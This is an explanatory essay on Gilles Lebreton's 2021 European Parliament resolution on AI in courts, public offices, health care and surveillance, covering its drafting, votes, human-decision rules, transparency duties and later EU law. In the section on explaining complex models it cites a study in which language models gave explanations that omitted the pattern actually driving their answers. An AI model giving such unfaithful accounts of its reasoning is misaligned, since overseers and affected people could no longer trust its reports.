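# Gilles Lebreton's European Parliament report on AI in public authority, justice, health and surveillance

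## How the report was written, adopted and received

On 20 January 2021 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on artificial intelligence and international law. Its longest part concerns weapons. Another part covers how governments may use AI in civil life, in courts, hospitals, public offices and surveillance of the public. The resolution began as a report of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Gilles Lebreton was the rapporteur, the member who drafted the report and steered it through the committee.

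Lebreton is a French professor of public law who sat in Parliament from 2014 to 2024 for the Front National, which became the Rassemblement National in 2018. At the time of the report, he belonged to the nationalist Identity and Democracy group. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, lists nine reports by him on its page *9 Reports of Gilles LEBRETON*. Several deal with narrow legal matters, such as requests to lift a colleague's immunity and a recast of EU design law.

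The AI text is an own-initiative report, a non-binding document in which Parliament states its view without a legislative proposal before it. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. Parliament can use an own-initiative report to set out its position before the Commission makes a proposal, and in early 2021 the Commission was preparing one on AI.

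### From working document to plenary vote

Lebreton became rapporteur on 27 January 2020, according to the official procedure file, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*. The procedure's title already mentioned civil uses and state authority, but his working document of 29 April devoted much of its space to the military. In the explanatory statement printed with the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), Lebreton writes that he added the civil chapter after several members asked for it when the committee debated the file on 16 June 2020. He chose to cover health and justice, which he considered especially sensitive. Other members wanted private international law included, so he added a part on that too, but kept it brief, citing Parliament's limits on the length of such reports.

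Lebreton's draft followed on 14 July, with 27 substantive paragraphs, eight of them on state authority. According to Parltrack, members tabled 135 amendments to it and another 252 to the opinions that four other committees were preparing. The final text has 95 substantive paragraphs, 26 of them in the chapter on state authority.

The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report on 10 December 2020 by 16 votes to 4, with no abstentions. Seven members of the centre-right European People's Party voted for it, along with three from Lebreton's group, two Conservatives, two liberals from Renew, one Green and one non-attached member. The four votes against came from Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens, Emmanuel Maurel of the Left and two other liberals. Lagodinsky and Maurel were shadow rapporteurs, the members who follow a file on behalf of their groups. The attendance list includes five Socialists,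 among them their shadow rapporteur Marcos Ros Sempere, but none is recorded as voting or abstaining, so the whole group apparently did not take part in the vote.

The plenary vote was much closer. Parliament adopted the resolution by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, without debating it that day. The defence publisher Janes called the adoption "overwhelming", although the majority was just under 53 per cent. In the same round of voting, reports on the European Arrest Warrant, the services market and the monitoring of EU law received between 120 and 139 votes against, according to the European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2021).

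Those totals do not show which groups opposed the text, but the separate votes suggest that autonomous weapons were part of the dispute. Members asked for separate votes on seven paragraphs, five of which concern such weapons. Parliament voted narrowly, by 360 to 314, to keep the wording in § 34 that treats them as a last resort and as lawful if a human keeps strict control. The vote on § 37, which covers the procedures for authorising their use, was 362 to 301. That paragraph is based on Lebreton's draft, and Ros Sempere had tried to delete it in committee. Members who wanted a complete ban had a reason to reject the whole resolution, whatever they thought of its civil chapter.

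The civil chapter contains much that the left had already supported, as its authorship shows. It was also disputed, and a passage on facial recognition passed by the narrowest majority, 345 to 323. But Parliament kept every paragraph that members singled out and rejected the only amendment, to the paragraph on mass surveillance, by 454 votes to 223. It therefore adopted the committee's text unchanged.

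### Who wrote the civil paragraphs

Lebreton wrote about a quarter of the chapter. The committee amendments show which text was his, because each one reproduces the passage it would change. The following breakdown comes from comparing the amendments and the other committees' opinions with the final text.

| Origin | Paragraphs | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Lebreton's draft, as amended | §§ 51, 58, 63–65, 67, 73 | Private technology groups, notice to citizens, health, justice |
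| Civil Liberties Committee's opinion | §§ 56, 57, 59–62, 66, 69–72, 75, 76 | Facial recognition, automated decisions, explainability, mass surveillance, social scoring, deepfakes |
| Other amendments and opinions | §§ 52–55, 68, 74 | Risk assessment, research, strategic resilience |

Lebreton's own paragraphs concern people who deal with the state as patients, litigants or applicants. Even these changed in committee. The two most useful collections for following the changes are Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Marcos ROS SEMPERE related to 2020/2013(INI)* and *15 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2013(INI)*. Lebreton wanted public authorities to tell people when a decision about them rested solely or largely on an AI system. Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish liberal, added that people could contest the decision. Lebreton wrote that people should have a right of access to a judge,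 who would be free to depart from the machine's suggestion. Ros Sempere proposed replacing "judge" with "public official", and the final text uses his wider term. Another amendment gave doctors the same freedom.

Ros Sempere had less success in trying to replace the draft's paragraphs on patients' data, equal access to care and judges' use of AI with general language about all public services. The committee kept those paragraphs and added some of the general language.

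Most of the paragraphs that people now remember from the resolution came from another committee, Civil Liberties, whose rapporteur was the Polish Conservative Patryk Jaki. It adopted its opinion on 17 November 2020 by 56 votes to 4. Thirteen of the chapter's 26 paragraphs repeat points from that opinion almost word for word, including those on facial recognition, mass surveillance and social scoring (the rating of citizens by public authorities), deepfakes (realistic forgeries made with AI), and explainability (the ability to say in usable terms how a system reached its output). Another point from the opinion, on humans who rely solely on a machine's recommendations, became § 22 in the military chapter.

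Most of this did not come from Jaki either. His draft opinion had five points, on matters such as fundamental rights, crime, human supervision and the pandemic. Members of his committee proposed the passages on deepfakes, facial recognition and explainability as new paragraphs, according to the amendments on Parltrack. Every Socialist and Green who voted on the finished opinion supported it, as did all six members of Lebreton's group. The four opponents were one French conservative and three members of the Left. This vote is the best reason to think that the resolution lost more votes in January over weapons, and perhaps over some reluctance to endorse a report under Lebreton's name, than over its civil demands.

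The final text shows that many people contributed to it. In § 53 and again in § 71, Parliament urges member states, in nearly identical words, to assess the risks before they automate activities of the state. A request about international child abduction cases, which Vázquez Lázara had proposed as a separate paragraph, appears at the end of § 72, after mass surveillance and social scoring. A faulty cross-reference also affects the substance. Under § 58, people who have been the subject of an AI-based decision should promptly receive "the information referred to in the preceding paragraph". In Lebreton's draft, the preceding paragraph was about telling users of public services that they could ask to deal with a professional. The committee dropped that paragraph, and § 58 now follows one on cybersecurity, so the reference, read literally, is to information about software vulnerabilities.

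### AI as a test of state authority

Lebreton's framing remains in the explanatory statement and in two paragraphs, § 51 and § 93. He presents the development of AI as a challenge to international law and, more broadly, to the authority of states, whereas EU texts on AI usually start from the consumer or the holder of fundamental rights. In his view, much of the danger to citizens comes from the weakening of the public bodies that are supposed to answer to them.

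In § 51 Parliament insists that member states reduce their dependence on foreign data. They must also make sure that powerful private groups, through their possession of the most advanced AI, do not come to challenge public authority, still less to replace it, particularly where a non-EU country owns the group. One might expect the foreign element to be the nationalist rapporteur's own. Yet his draft spoke only of "powerful private groups". The reference to third-country owners came in through amendment 90, together with a proviso that states must not significantly distort the market. (The English draft also lost a "not" along the way, so that member states had to ensure that private groups *did* challenge the state's authority. Ros Sempere, who had also tabled an amendment to delete the paragraph, was among those who put the word back.)

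The worry behind § 51 is serious, but the paragraph contains little a government could act on. It has no rule for public procurement and no test for when dependence has become too great. It also doesn't deal with the more ordinary case in which a ministry buys a system from a large supplier, comes to rely on it, and finds after some years that nobody on its staff can check or replace it. The state has then lost the means to exercise part of its authority, even though no company has challenged that authority. The proviso about the market also works against the obvious remedy, which is to favour domestic or publicly owned suppliers.

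Paragraph 93 states a broader principle, that AI is a scientific advance that must not undermine the law and must always remain subject to it, including the law of the member states. Lebreton had written that the "power of algorithms" must never lead to the flouting of democracy and the rule of law, and had called this the principle that guided his drafting. Vázquez Lázara added fundamental rights to the list. Ros Sempere proposed removing both the phrase about algorithms and the remark about the guiding principle, and neither is in the final version. Paragraph 93 adds nothing to the law, since AI was never exempt from the EU treaties or national constitutions. It is useful as a rule of interpretation, under which an existing safeguard, such as the right to a fair trial, takes precedence over a new system that does not fit it.

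Lebreton ends the explanatory statement with a quotation from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who warned that we are most completely at the mercy of technology when we regard it as neutral. This is slightly at odds with Lebreton's remarks in the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*. He said there that AI "must always remain a tool" for assisting decisions and must never relieve humans of their responsibility, whereas Heidegger objected to people thinking of technology as a mere tool. The two can be reconciled if Lebreton meant that the law has to keep AI a tool, because it will not stay one by itself once officials come to rely on it. That reading fits well with the civil chapter, which repeatedly insists that a human be able to depart from the machine's answer.

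### Reception and influence

The day after the vote, Lebreton announced the final adoption of what he called the Rassemblement National's report on AI. He said its purpose was to make recommendations for three areas of state sovereignty: the military, justice and health. *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary that quotes this statement, adds that he expected the resolution to shape future EU rules. His list is closer to his draft than to the adopted text, which added surveillance, facial recognition and deepfakes to the civil subjects of justice and health.

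Lebreton said in the press release that the report was meant to prepare the Commission's legislative proposal. The Commission published that proposal, for what became the AI Act, three months later, on 21 April 2021. Its explanatory memorandum does not name his resolution, although it cites Parliament's October 2020 resolutions on ethics, liability and copyright. It also cites Parliament's work on AI in criminal matters and in education and culture, on which the plenary had not yet held a final vote.

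The Commission's formal reply to Parliament, SP(2021)223, is dated 9 July 2021, eleven weeks after the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, so any concessions in the reply came too late to affect the first version of the law. The resolution may still have had some looser influence, since officials read resolutions that they do not cite. But where the proposal and the resolution agree, they more likely drew on a common source. For example, the Commission's own expert group had recommended a ban on mass scoring of citizens in 2019, and the October 2020 resolutions on ethics and liability were formal requests for legislation, which Lebreton's was not.

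Two EU laws now cover much of the civil chapter's subject matter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which already applied when Parliament voted, governs the handling of personal data and restricts decisions about people that machines make without real human involvement. The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, including many in courts and public administration, and imposes transparency duties.

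The AI Act applies in stages. Its bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and its first obligations for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Transparency duties, including those on deepfakes, followed on 2 August 2026. The original law set the same date for the high-risk requirements, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in courts and public offices, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

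## The human decision in courts, public offices and medicine

Parliament lets judges, officials and doctors use AI as long as a human makes the decision and is responsible for it. This applies Lebreton's idea of AI as a tool to all three professions. The rules differ slightly for each, and the differences start to matter when a person comes to rely on AI.

### Judges

Parliament is open to AI in the courtroom. In § 67 it notes that courts increasingly use AI to reach decisions that are faster, more rational and closer to the law, and it welcomes the prospect of shorter proceedings. In § 69 it adds that AI could help collect and analyse data and protect victims. It wants any research on this to include impact assessments and safeguards against bias.

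But under the same paragraph, AI cannot replace a human in passing judgment or taking a decision. Parliament repeats this in slightly weaker form in § 92, which covers judgments and any *final* decision. That leaves some room for software to settle smaller matters along the way, such as the order in which a court hears its cases. Under § 73, judges can never give up their final responsibility, and the parties keep any right of appeal that national law gives them.

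The most practical demand is also in § 92. Courts that use AI-derived evidence "should be obliged to give reasons for their decisions", according to the European Parliament's summary. A judge who must explain in writing why she trusts a program's identification of a voice first has to form a view on it, and an appeal court can then check that view. But the duty covers only evidence, so § 92 adds nothing to a judge's ordinary duty to give reasons when she adopts a language model's draft judgment or a program's figure for damages.

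AI is more likely to help judges in this way than to replace them. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, a research article on the European debate, finds that current legal technology mostly assists judges and does not rule in their place. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, wants it to stay that way, according to Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025). A ban on robot judges therefore requires little change from courts at present. Parliament does not address the harder question of how a judge should treat a plausible draft that arrives before she has read the file.

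### Officials

Under § 73, everyone has a right of access to a public official. The official has a right to make the decision personally and to depart from the AI's suggestion when the details of the case require it.

The committee's late change from "judge" to "public official" left an odd paragraph that begins with AI in the justice system, moves on to officials and ends with judges. Wahl (2021), in *EP Input on AI*, a summary for criminal lawyers, lists the official's power to depart from AI among Parliament's positions on justice. It makes more sense to read the power as covering officials outside the courts too, because § 74 goes straight on to "all these uses" in the public and administrative spheres. Still, a tax or benefits office could argue that it applies only to the justice system.

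Besides the risk assessments in §§ 53 and 71, Parliament wants member states to consider safeguards such as supervision by a qualified professional and rules of professional ethics. In § 58 Parliament attributes the same safeguards to Directive 2018/958, which makes governments check that new rules on regulated professions are proportionate and has nothing to do with AI. The safeguards therefore suit judges and doctors, who have qualifications and codes of ethics, better than they suit many of the people who process benefit claims, who have neither. Governments need only "consider" the safeguards, and neither § 53 nor § 71 obliges them to publish a risk assessment or to drop a project that does badly in one.

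### Doctors and patients

In § 63 Parliament lists the medical uses of AI that it expects to grow, including diagnostic algorithms, robot-assisted surgery, smart prostheses, social robots for older people, digital therapies for some people with mental illness, and software that forecasts epidemics. Under § 65 all such uses must respect the Hippocratic Oath, so that the doctor always has "the possibility and the responsibility" (in the French text) of departing from the AI's solution.

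The amendment on this point, which Parltrack reproduces, was plainer. It let the doctor always deviate from the computer's suggestion while "maintaining responsibility for any decision". Under either wording, a doctor cannot defend a mistake by saying that the computer suggested it. This rule is strict, since the doctor usually cannot inspect the program and may not have chosen it, and § 65 does not mention the hospital that bought it or the company that built it.

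A doctor's right to depart from a program's suggestion suits diagnostic software, but it fits much of the list in § 63 less well. A smart prosthesis adjusts itself continuously, a digital therapy may run on a patient's phone while the doctor is elsewhere, and epidemic software informs a ministry. The more general requirement in § 3 is more useful for these, since it requires that a human be able to correct, halt or disable a system that behaves in unforeseen ways.

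Parliament's remaining conditions for AI in health care are that patients' data must not spread uncontrolled (§ 64), that patients must have equal access to care, and that AI must preserve the relationship between patient and doctor (§ 65). Parliament does not explain which uses of data count as uncontrolled. The GDPR already gave health data special protection, and EU law has since become much more specific. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, sets up a permit system under which researchers and companies can reuse medical records, including to train algorithms, unless the patient opts out. EU law has no comparable rules for the relationship between patient and doctor, which is probably too hard to define in a regulation.

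### When a human only approves

All these rules depend on being able to tell when a human has decided. A machine can decide alone, as when a program stops a benefit and sends out the letter. A human can approve the machine's output, or can read the file, weigh the output against it and then decide. Approval is the difficult case because it looks the same in the written record as a real human decision.

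Suppose a benefits office uses a program to score claims for fraud risk. (In February 2020, a court in The Hague found that SyRI, a Dutch government system with a similar purpose, breached the right to private life.) An official opens a claim with a high score, looks at it for a minute and stops the payment.

In § 61 Parliament recalls that the GDPR prohibits decisions based exclusively on automated processing if they have adverse legal effects on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Read literally, "exclusively" means that the prohibition does not cover a benefits office where a person presses a button to issue the system's decision. Amendment 70, proposed earlier in the Civil Liberties Committee, would have made the paragraph somewhat stronger. It would have required any authorising law to provide at least a right to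 human intervention, and it stated that decisions by state authorities almost always have legal effects. The final text includes neither point.

Parliament comes closer to addressing the problem in § 22, which warns of the obvious risks when a human decides by relying exclusively on data, profiles and recommendations from machines. That describes the benefits official well, but the paragraph contains no rule that would make the decision invalid. It calls for human intervention, and for an independent authority to audit high-risk systems that public or military authorities use. The paragraph is in the military chapter, where few people who run a benefits office would look for it.

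Under § 73, the official had the right to decide personally and to depart from the score, but she chose not to use it. The right would protect her from a manager who insisted that she follow the program. It does little for the claimant when the official agrees with the program without looking, or when she has sixty more claims to clear before lunch. Elsewhere Parliament asks for "meaningful" human control (§ 3) and genuine human oversight (§ 52), but it never specifies how much review is enough. A usable test would have to cover how much time the official has, whether she sees the evidence behind the score, and whether she can depart from it without having to justify herself to a superior.

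Parliament was also less sure of its position than §§ 69 and 92 suggest. In § 68 it wants to establish whether it is appropriate to delegate law-enforcement decisions partly to AI, while keeping human control over the final decision. This is the same arrangement as in the benefits office, but here Parliament treats it as an open question, in a field where a wrong decision can deprive someone of their liberty. The paragraph can still be reconciled with the others, since a human makes the final decision.

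A member of the Civil Liberties Committee had proposed a firmer line in Amendment 73, which called for a ban on automated legal and administrative decisions that people cannot contest. The amendment also stated that a human who can be held accountable must always take the final decision in the exercise of state authority, and it warned about humans who rely solely on machines. The committee's adopted opinion contains the warning, which became § 22, but not the ban. Parliament supports a right to contest AI-based decisions in § 58, but the text has no general rule for both public offices and courts that a human must take the final decision.

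### What EU law now requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision behind § 61, has no such general rule either. Alberti, writing on public administration, describes it as a ban on automated decisions with three exceptions. PANELFIT's *Focussing on profiling issues*, guidance from an EU-funded data protection project, lists these as the person's consent, a contract with the person, or a law that authorises the decision. Public bodies will normally need the law, because consent means little when the authority asking for it also controls the person's income. A national parliament can therefore allow a machine to decide benefit claims alone, if it lays down safeguards. The European Parliament accepted this in § 61, although it is hard to reconcile with § 73, because no official takes the decision personally when the law lets a machine decide alone.

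The law is now stricter than the resolution about humans merely approving a machine's output. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender decided. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lose protection because one company calculates the score and another acts on it.

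By the same reasoning, the fraud score in the benefits case could be the decision, even if an official spends a minute on the case afterwards. This is uncertain because the Court did not define "strongly", and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The score in *SCHUFA* also came from a separate company, while a benefits office may produce its own, but it would be strange if an authority could avoid the rule by doing the scoring itself. A national law authorising the practice is more likely to exempt it.

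The AI Act approaches the problem through the design of the system. It sets duties of transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) describes the systems that authorities use as high-risk under the Act, which is a little too broad, because that category covers only the uses listed in Annex III and certain regulated products. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, and systems that help courts research facts and law and apply the law to a case. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), stop the system, and disregard or reverse its output. Deployers, the organisations that use such a system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence,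 training and authority.

These duties are due to apply to uses in courts and public offices only from December 2027. They settle several questions that Parliament left open but set no minimum for the review itself, so an official who understands automation bias may still approve a score in a minute. The Act is weaker than the resolution on judges in one respect, because its statement that the final decision must remain human is in a recital, part of the Act's introductory explanation, which has no binding force of its own.

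Italy has come closest to Parliament's three rules. Its Law 132 of 2025 reserves all decisions on the law, the facts and the evidence for judges, leaves medical decisions to doctors, and makes the human official solely responsible for administrative acts. Ferrari Zumbini points out that the law also directs public authorities to use AI to increase efficiency and shorten procedures. This will often conflict with human control, because an easy way to shorten a procedure is to spend less time checking the AI's output.

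### Whether human review works

The best evidence on officials comes from people doing comparable work in private firms. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 report by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers correct a biased system. In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair.

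The overseers were as likely to follow advice from the biased AI as from the fair one, according to the European Commission's summary. An early abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues put the rate at 55 per cent for both. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy research unit, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

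The 55 per cent figure may reflect very little deference to the AI. If each decision was a choice between two applicants, someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), in an earlier account of the same experiment, reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The problem seems to be that the overseers could not tell good advice from bad, and brought biases of their own. A right to depart from the AI's advice does not help much in that situation, because people depart from it in the wrong cases.

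This result probably holds outside the experiment too, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions and an official sees one recommendation at a time. If a program marks down foreign-born claimants by a few points, no single file will look wrong. Parliament asked in § 75 for training so that staff can detect bias in data sets, which is worthwhile but is a different skill from judging an individual claim. The audits in § 22 are better suited to finding such patterns, as long as the auditors look at the final decisions as well as the software.

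Doctors may also lose the skill they need to disagree with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).

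The drop of six percentage points is large, and the 19 doctors were all experienced, but the study does not establish that AI makes doctors worse, because it was observational and other things changed as well. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so tired or hurried doctors could explain part of the fall. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, lower than the rate before AI was introduced, which also suggests that something besides lost skill contributed. The study did not test whether doctors wrongly accept an AI's suggestion. Its results are still a reason to check doctors' unaided performance from time to time, particularly since the right in § 65 does little for a doctor who no longer has an independent opinion.

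### Accountability without better accuracy

If human review often fails to improve decisions and AI systems keep getting better, one might ask why a human should decide at all. A doctor who overrules a more accurate program will, on average, harm patients. Parliament offers no evidence that humans decide more accurately, and in § 67 it associates AI with more rational decisions.

The best answer is that a human decision also serves accountability, which does not depend on accuracy. *Why tech is not just a tool*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, concedes that social workers, police officers and judges are biased too, but argues that they represent the state, that they know the social context of their decisions, and that the people affected can challenge them. One can go further and argue that the state acts in its citizens' name, so a person holding public office must make its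 decisions. This argument is much stronger for courts and public offices than for medicine, where most patients would probably care more about getting the better diagnosis than about who is responsible for it.

Accountability, however, also requires reasons. Administrative law scholars Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue that public bodies can use automated systems lawfully if they give detailed reasons, especially about the information and data they used, and that any kind of human review depends on such reasons. The benefits official also falls short of this standard. She is to blame if the decision is wrong, but she can't explain it, because she knows only the score. It would have been a modest change to extend to officials the duty to give reasons that § 92 places on courts. She would at least have had to write down why she stopped the payment, and a claimant or a tribunal could have seen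 whether she had any ground besides the score.

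## Transparency of public algorithms and labelling of deepfakes

People can ask for reasons or a human review only if they know that a program played a part in the decision. Dutch tax authorities used an AI tool to detect fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it made thousands of mistakes. The families it flagged had no way of finding out why, according to *PLP Briefing House of Commons AI Debate* (2023) by the British legal charity Public Law Project. When some of them challenged the decisions, officials said they had no access to the algorithm's inputs and could not explain how it had reached its results.

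Parliament's remedy is transparency, a word it uses for several duties set out across seven paragraphs. To tell these duties apart, suppose a city uses an AI system to rate applications for market-stall licences. A trader gets a low rating, and an official refuses her application.

| Duty | Paragraphs | What the trader would get |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the public that authorities use AI | §§ 73, 74 | The chance to learn, before she applies, that the city uses such a system |
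| Tell the person affected | § 58 | A notice that the refusal drew on an AI system |
| Explain how the system reaches its output | §§ 22, 23, 62 | Perhaps the factors behind her rating, though Parliament does not specify who receives the explanation |
| Assess the impact before deployment | § 62 | Nothing directly, since the city need not publish the assessment |
| Submit to periodic independent audits | § 22 | No reason for her own refusal, but possibly evidence of a wider bias |
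| Allow a challenge | §§ 52, 58 | A review of the refusal, without AI if she prefers |

### Notice, challenge and audit

Telling the public is the easiest of these duties to meet, and without it the others may never be applied. From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised those with worse ratings more closely. *When is a decision automated* recounts that the public did not know about the tool until campaigners took up the matter in 2020. A rejected applicant could not have learned of the sorting from her rejection letter. Lebreton's draft called for public information only about AI in the justice system, and § 73 still does. Ros Sempere proposed what became § 74, which extends the duty to the "public and administrative sphere". Neither paragraph specifies what the public should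 be told, such as the system's purpose, its supplier or its error rate.

The committee broadened the duty to tell the person affected. The draft covered decisions based "solely or largely" on an AI system's output, as the amendments on Parltrack show, so the city could have argued that its official had mainly considered other things. The committee dropped those words, and § 58 now covers any decision an authority bases on information from an AI system. This closes the loophole but may cover too much. On a literal reading, the trader should receive a notice even if an official only used an AI search tool to find the relevant by-law, and people who receive such notices with every letter will soon stop reading them.

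Because of its faulty cross-reference, § 58 also promises the trader information without specifying any. Restoring the paragraph that the committee dropped would not help, since that paragraph, which Parltrack reproduces in an amendment, had no list of facts about the system. It promised only a professional to deal with, without undue delay. The trader therefore lost the chance to speak to someone before the refusal, but no information about her rating. (Article 50 of the AI Act now requires systems that interact with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. It gives nobody a right to a human instead.)

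The Legal Affairs Committee could have used better material from the Internal Market Committee's opinion, which is annexed to the European Parliament's report. The opinion insisted that algorithms be explainable and unbiased and meet minimum standards of transparency. The Legal Affairs Committee took the opening words of § 58 from the same point in the opinion but left this sentence out.

The most unusual demand in § 58 is the right to have a challenge settled without AI, which the European Parliament's press release reduced to an option to appeal. This right is presumably meant to stop the city from answering a complaint about a rating by running the system again. Taken strictly, it would also stop the reviewing official from using AI to translate a document, and AI is hard to avoid now that so much office software includes it. A narrower rule, requiring the reviewer to form her own view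 before seeing the rating, would protect the trader nearly as well.

Members agreed much more widely on explainability than on independent audits. According to the European Parliament's record, they adopted the first part of § 22, which calls for transparency, explainability and human intervention, by 668 votes to 2. The second part, on stress tests and periodic audits by an independent authority, passed by 386 to 253. The same authority would also supervise military systems, so some members who voted against the second part may not have objected to audits of a licensing office.

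### Explaining a complex model

Parliament wants algorithms to be explainable whenever public authorities use AI (§ 62), and it stresses the need to verify how high-risk systems reach decisions (§ 23). A city that uses a points system to allocate market stalls can easily explain a decision, for example by showing a trader that she lost ten points for paying her last stall rent late. A large neural network's decisions are harder to explain because the network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and no single one corresponds to a reason.

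Engineers often explain such a model after the fact. They change the inputs slightly, record how the output changes, and fit a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the trader's. The simple model may suggest that the late rent counted most, but it is a separate model, and two methods of this kind can give different explanations of the same rating. According to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, after-the-fact explanations are too unreliable to identify or overturn unfair decisions, so a right to explanation works only when people can interpret the model itself. The article acknowledges that complex models tend to be more accurate, but gives this less weight because, it argues, there are independent reasons to limit automation where decisions deserve public scrutiny.

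For a market licence, using a simple model may lose little accuracy. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones from structured data, such as the answers on an application form. The loss is greater if the system has to read a business plan, for which a language model is the obvious tool. A language model can also explain its rating, but the explanation is poor evidence of what produced the rating. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

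Still, the trader needs reasons for the refusal, which are different from a description of the model. In *Case 2*, Zußner (2026) discusses a licence refused to a Ms Tramp under Austrian law. The refusal is unlawful because the authority gave insufficient reasons. It does not matter that she does not know the source code, since an authority can give adequate reasons without it, and she could see the code on appeal only if it were in the case file. On this approach, the city has to set out the facts, the rule it applied and why they led to the refusal. If the official can't do that without pointing to the rating, the refusal should fail, however the model works. Galetta and Hofmann add that the system's programming must also comply with the principles of good administration, whether the authority wrote the software or bought it, so the city could not excuse itself by blaming its supplier.

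A test can expose a bias that shows only across many decisions, such as lower ratings for everyone from the trader's district, which the reasons for a single decision would not reveal. An auditor could take a thousand old applications, change only the address, and compare the ratings. This requires access to the system but no understanding of how it works, so the audits in § 22 and the assessments in § 62 are useful even if nobody can explain the model faithfully. The trader still needs reasons, because these checks do not explain why the city refused her.

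### The applicant's rights today

The GDPR comes closest to filling the gap in § 58. Its Article 15 gives people who are subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, including which of her data went into the assessment and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. If the credit agency claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh her right to the information against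 the agency's interest in secrecy.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the trader how far different data would have changed the result. This is a clever way to handle complex models, because the city can rerun the system with her rent marked as paid on time and report the result, which is correct for that change even if nobody understands the model. But it does not show whether late rent should count against her. She would also have to show that the decision was automated within the meaning of Article 22, which is uncertain when an official signs the refusal.

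The AI Act has no such condition. Under its Article 86, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other articles correspond to Parliament's remaining demands:

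- Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to make or assist decisions about people to tell those people.
- Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of these systems.
- Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment.

None of this would help the trader, because Annex III covers things like housing benefit but not market licences. Her position is typical, since the Act's obligations affect only a very small part of the automated systems that public authorities use, according to *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law*. Authorities also have until 2030 to bring some older systems into line. The Austrian social affairs ministry's consumer guide, *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), gives August 2026 as the start of the right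 to an explanation, but in practice the right depends on the high-risk rules, which the EU has since postponed to December 2027.

The Act also provides too little publicity where the Home Office case suggests it matters most. Authorities register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section of the database. A visa-sorting tool in an EU country would therefore be missing from the public register, although applicants should still receive individual notice. Negotiators dropped a requirement to involve civil society and affected people in the impact assessments. The Act also has no periodic audits like those in § 22. For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system before selling it, and national authorities may inspect it later.

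The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a wider reach, covering the AI activities of public authorities and of private bodies acting for them (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In principle, that includes a licensing office. Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Article 14 of the convention requires states to document systems that could significantly affect human rights and, where appropriate, to give the people affected enough information to contest a decision. But "where appropriate" gives governments considerable discretion, and the convention has no court of its own. The trader would probably do better to rely on her city's ordinary duty to give reasons.

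### Deepfakes

In § 76 Parliament asks people who make deepfakes to disclose them. It fears that they will use false photos, recordings and videos to blackmail people, fabricate news, and try to undermine public trust or sway public debate. It also fears that such disinformation could destabilise countries and influence elections. These dangers are mainly to the state, which explains why deepfakes appear in a chapter on state authority.

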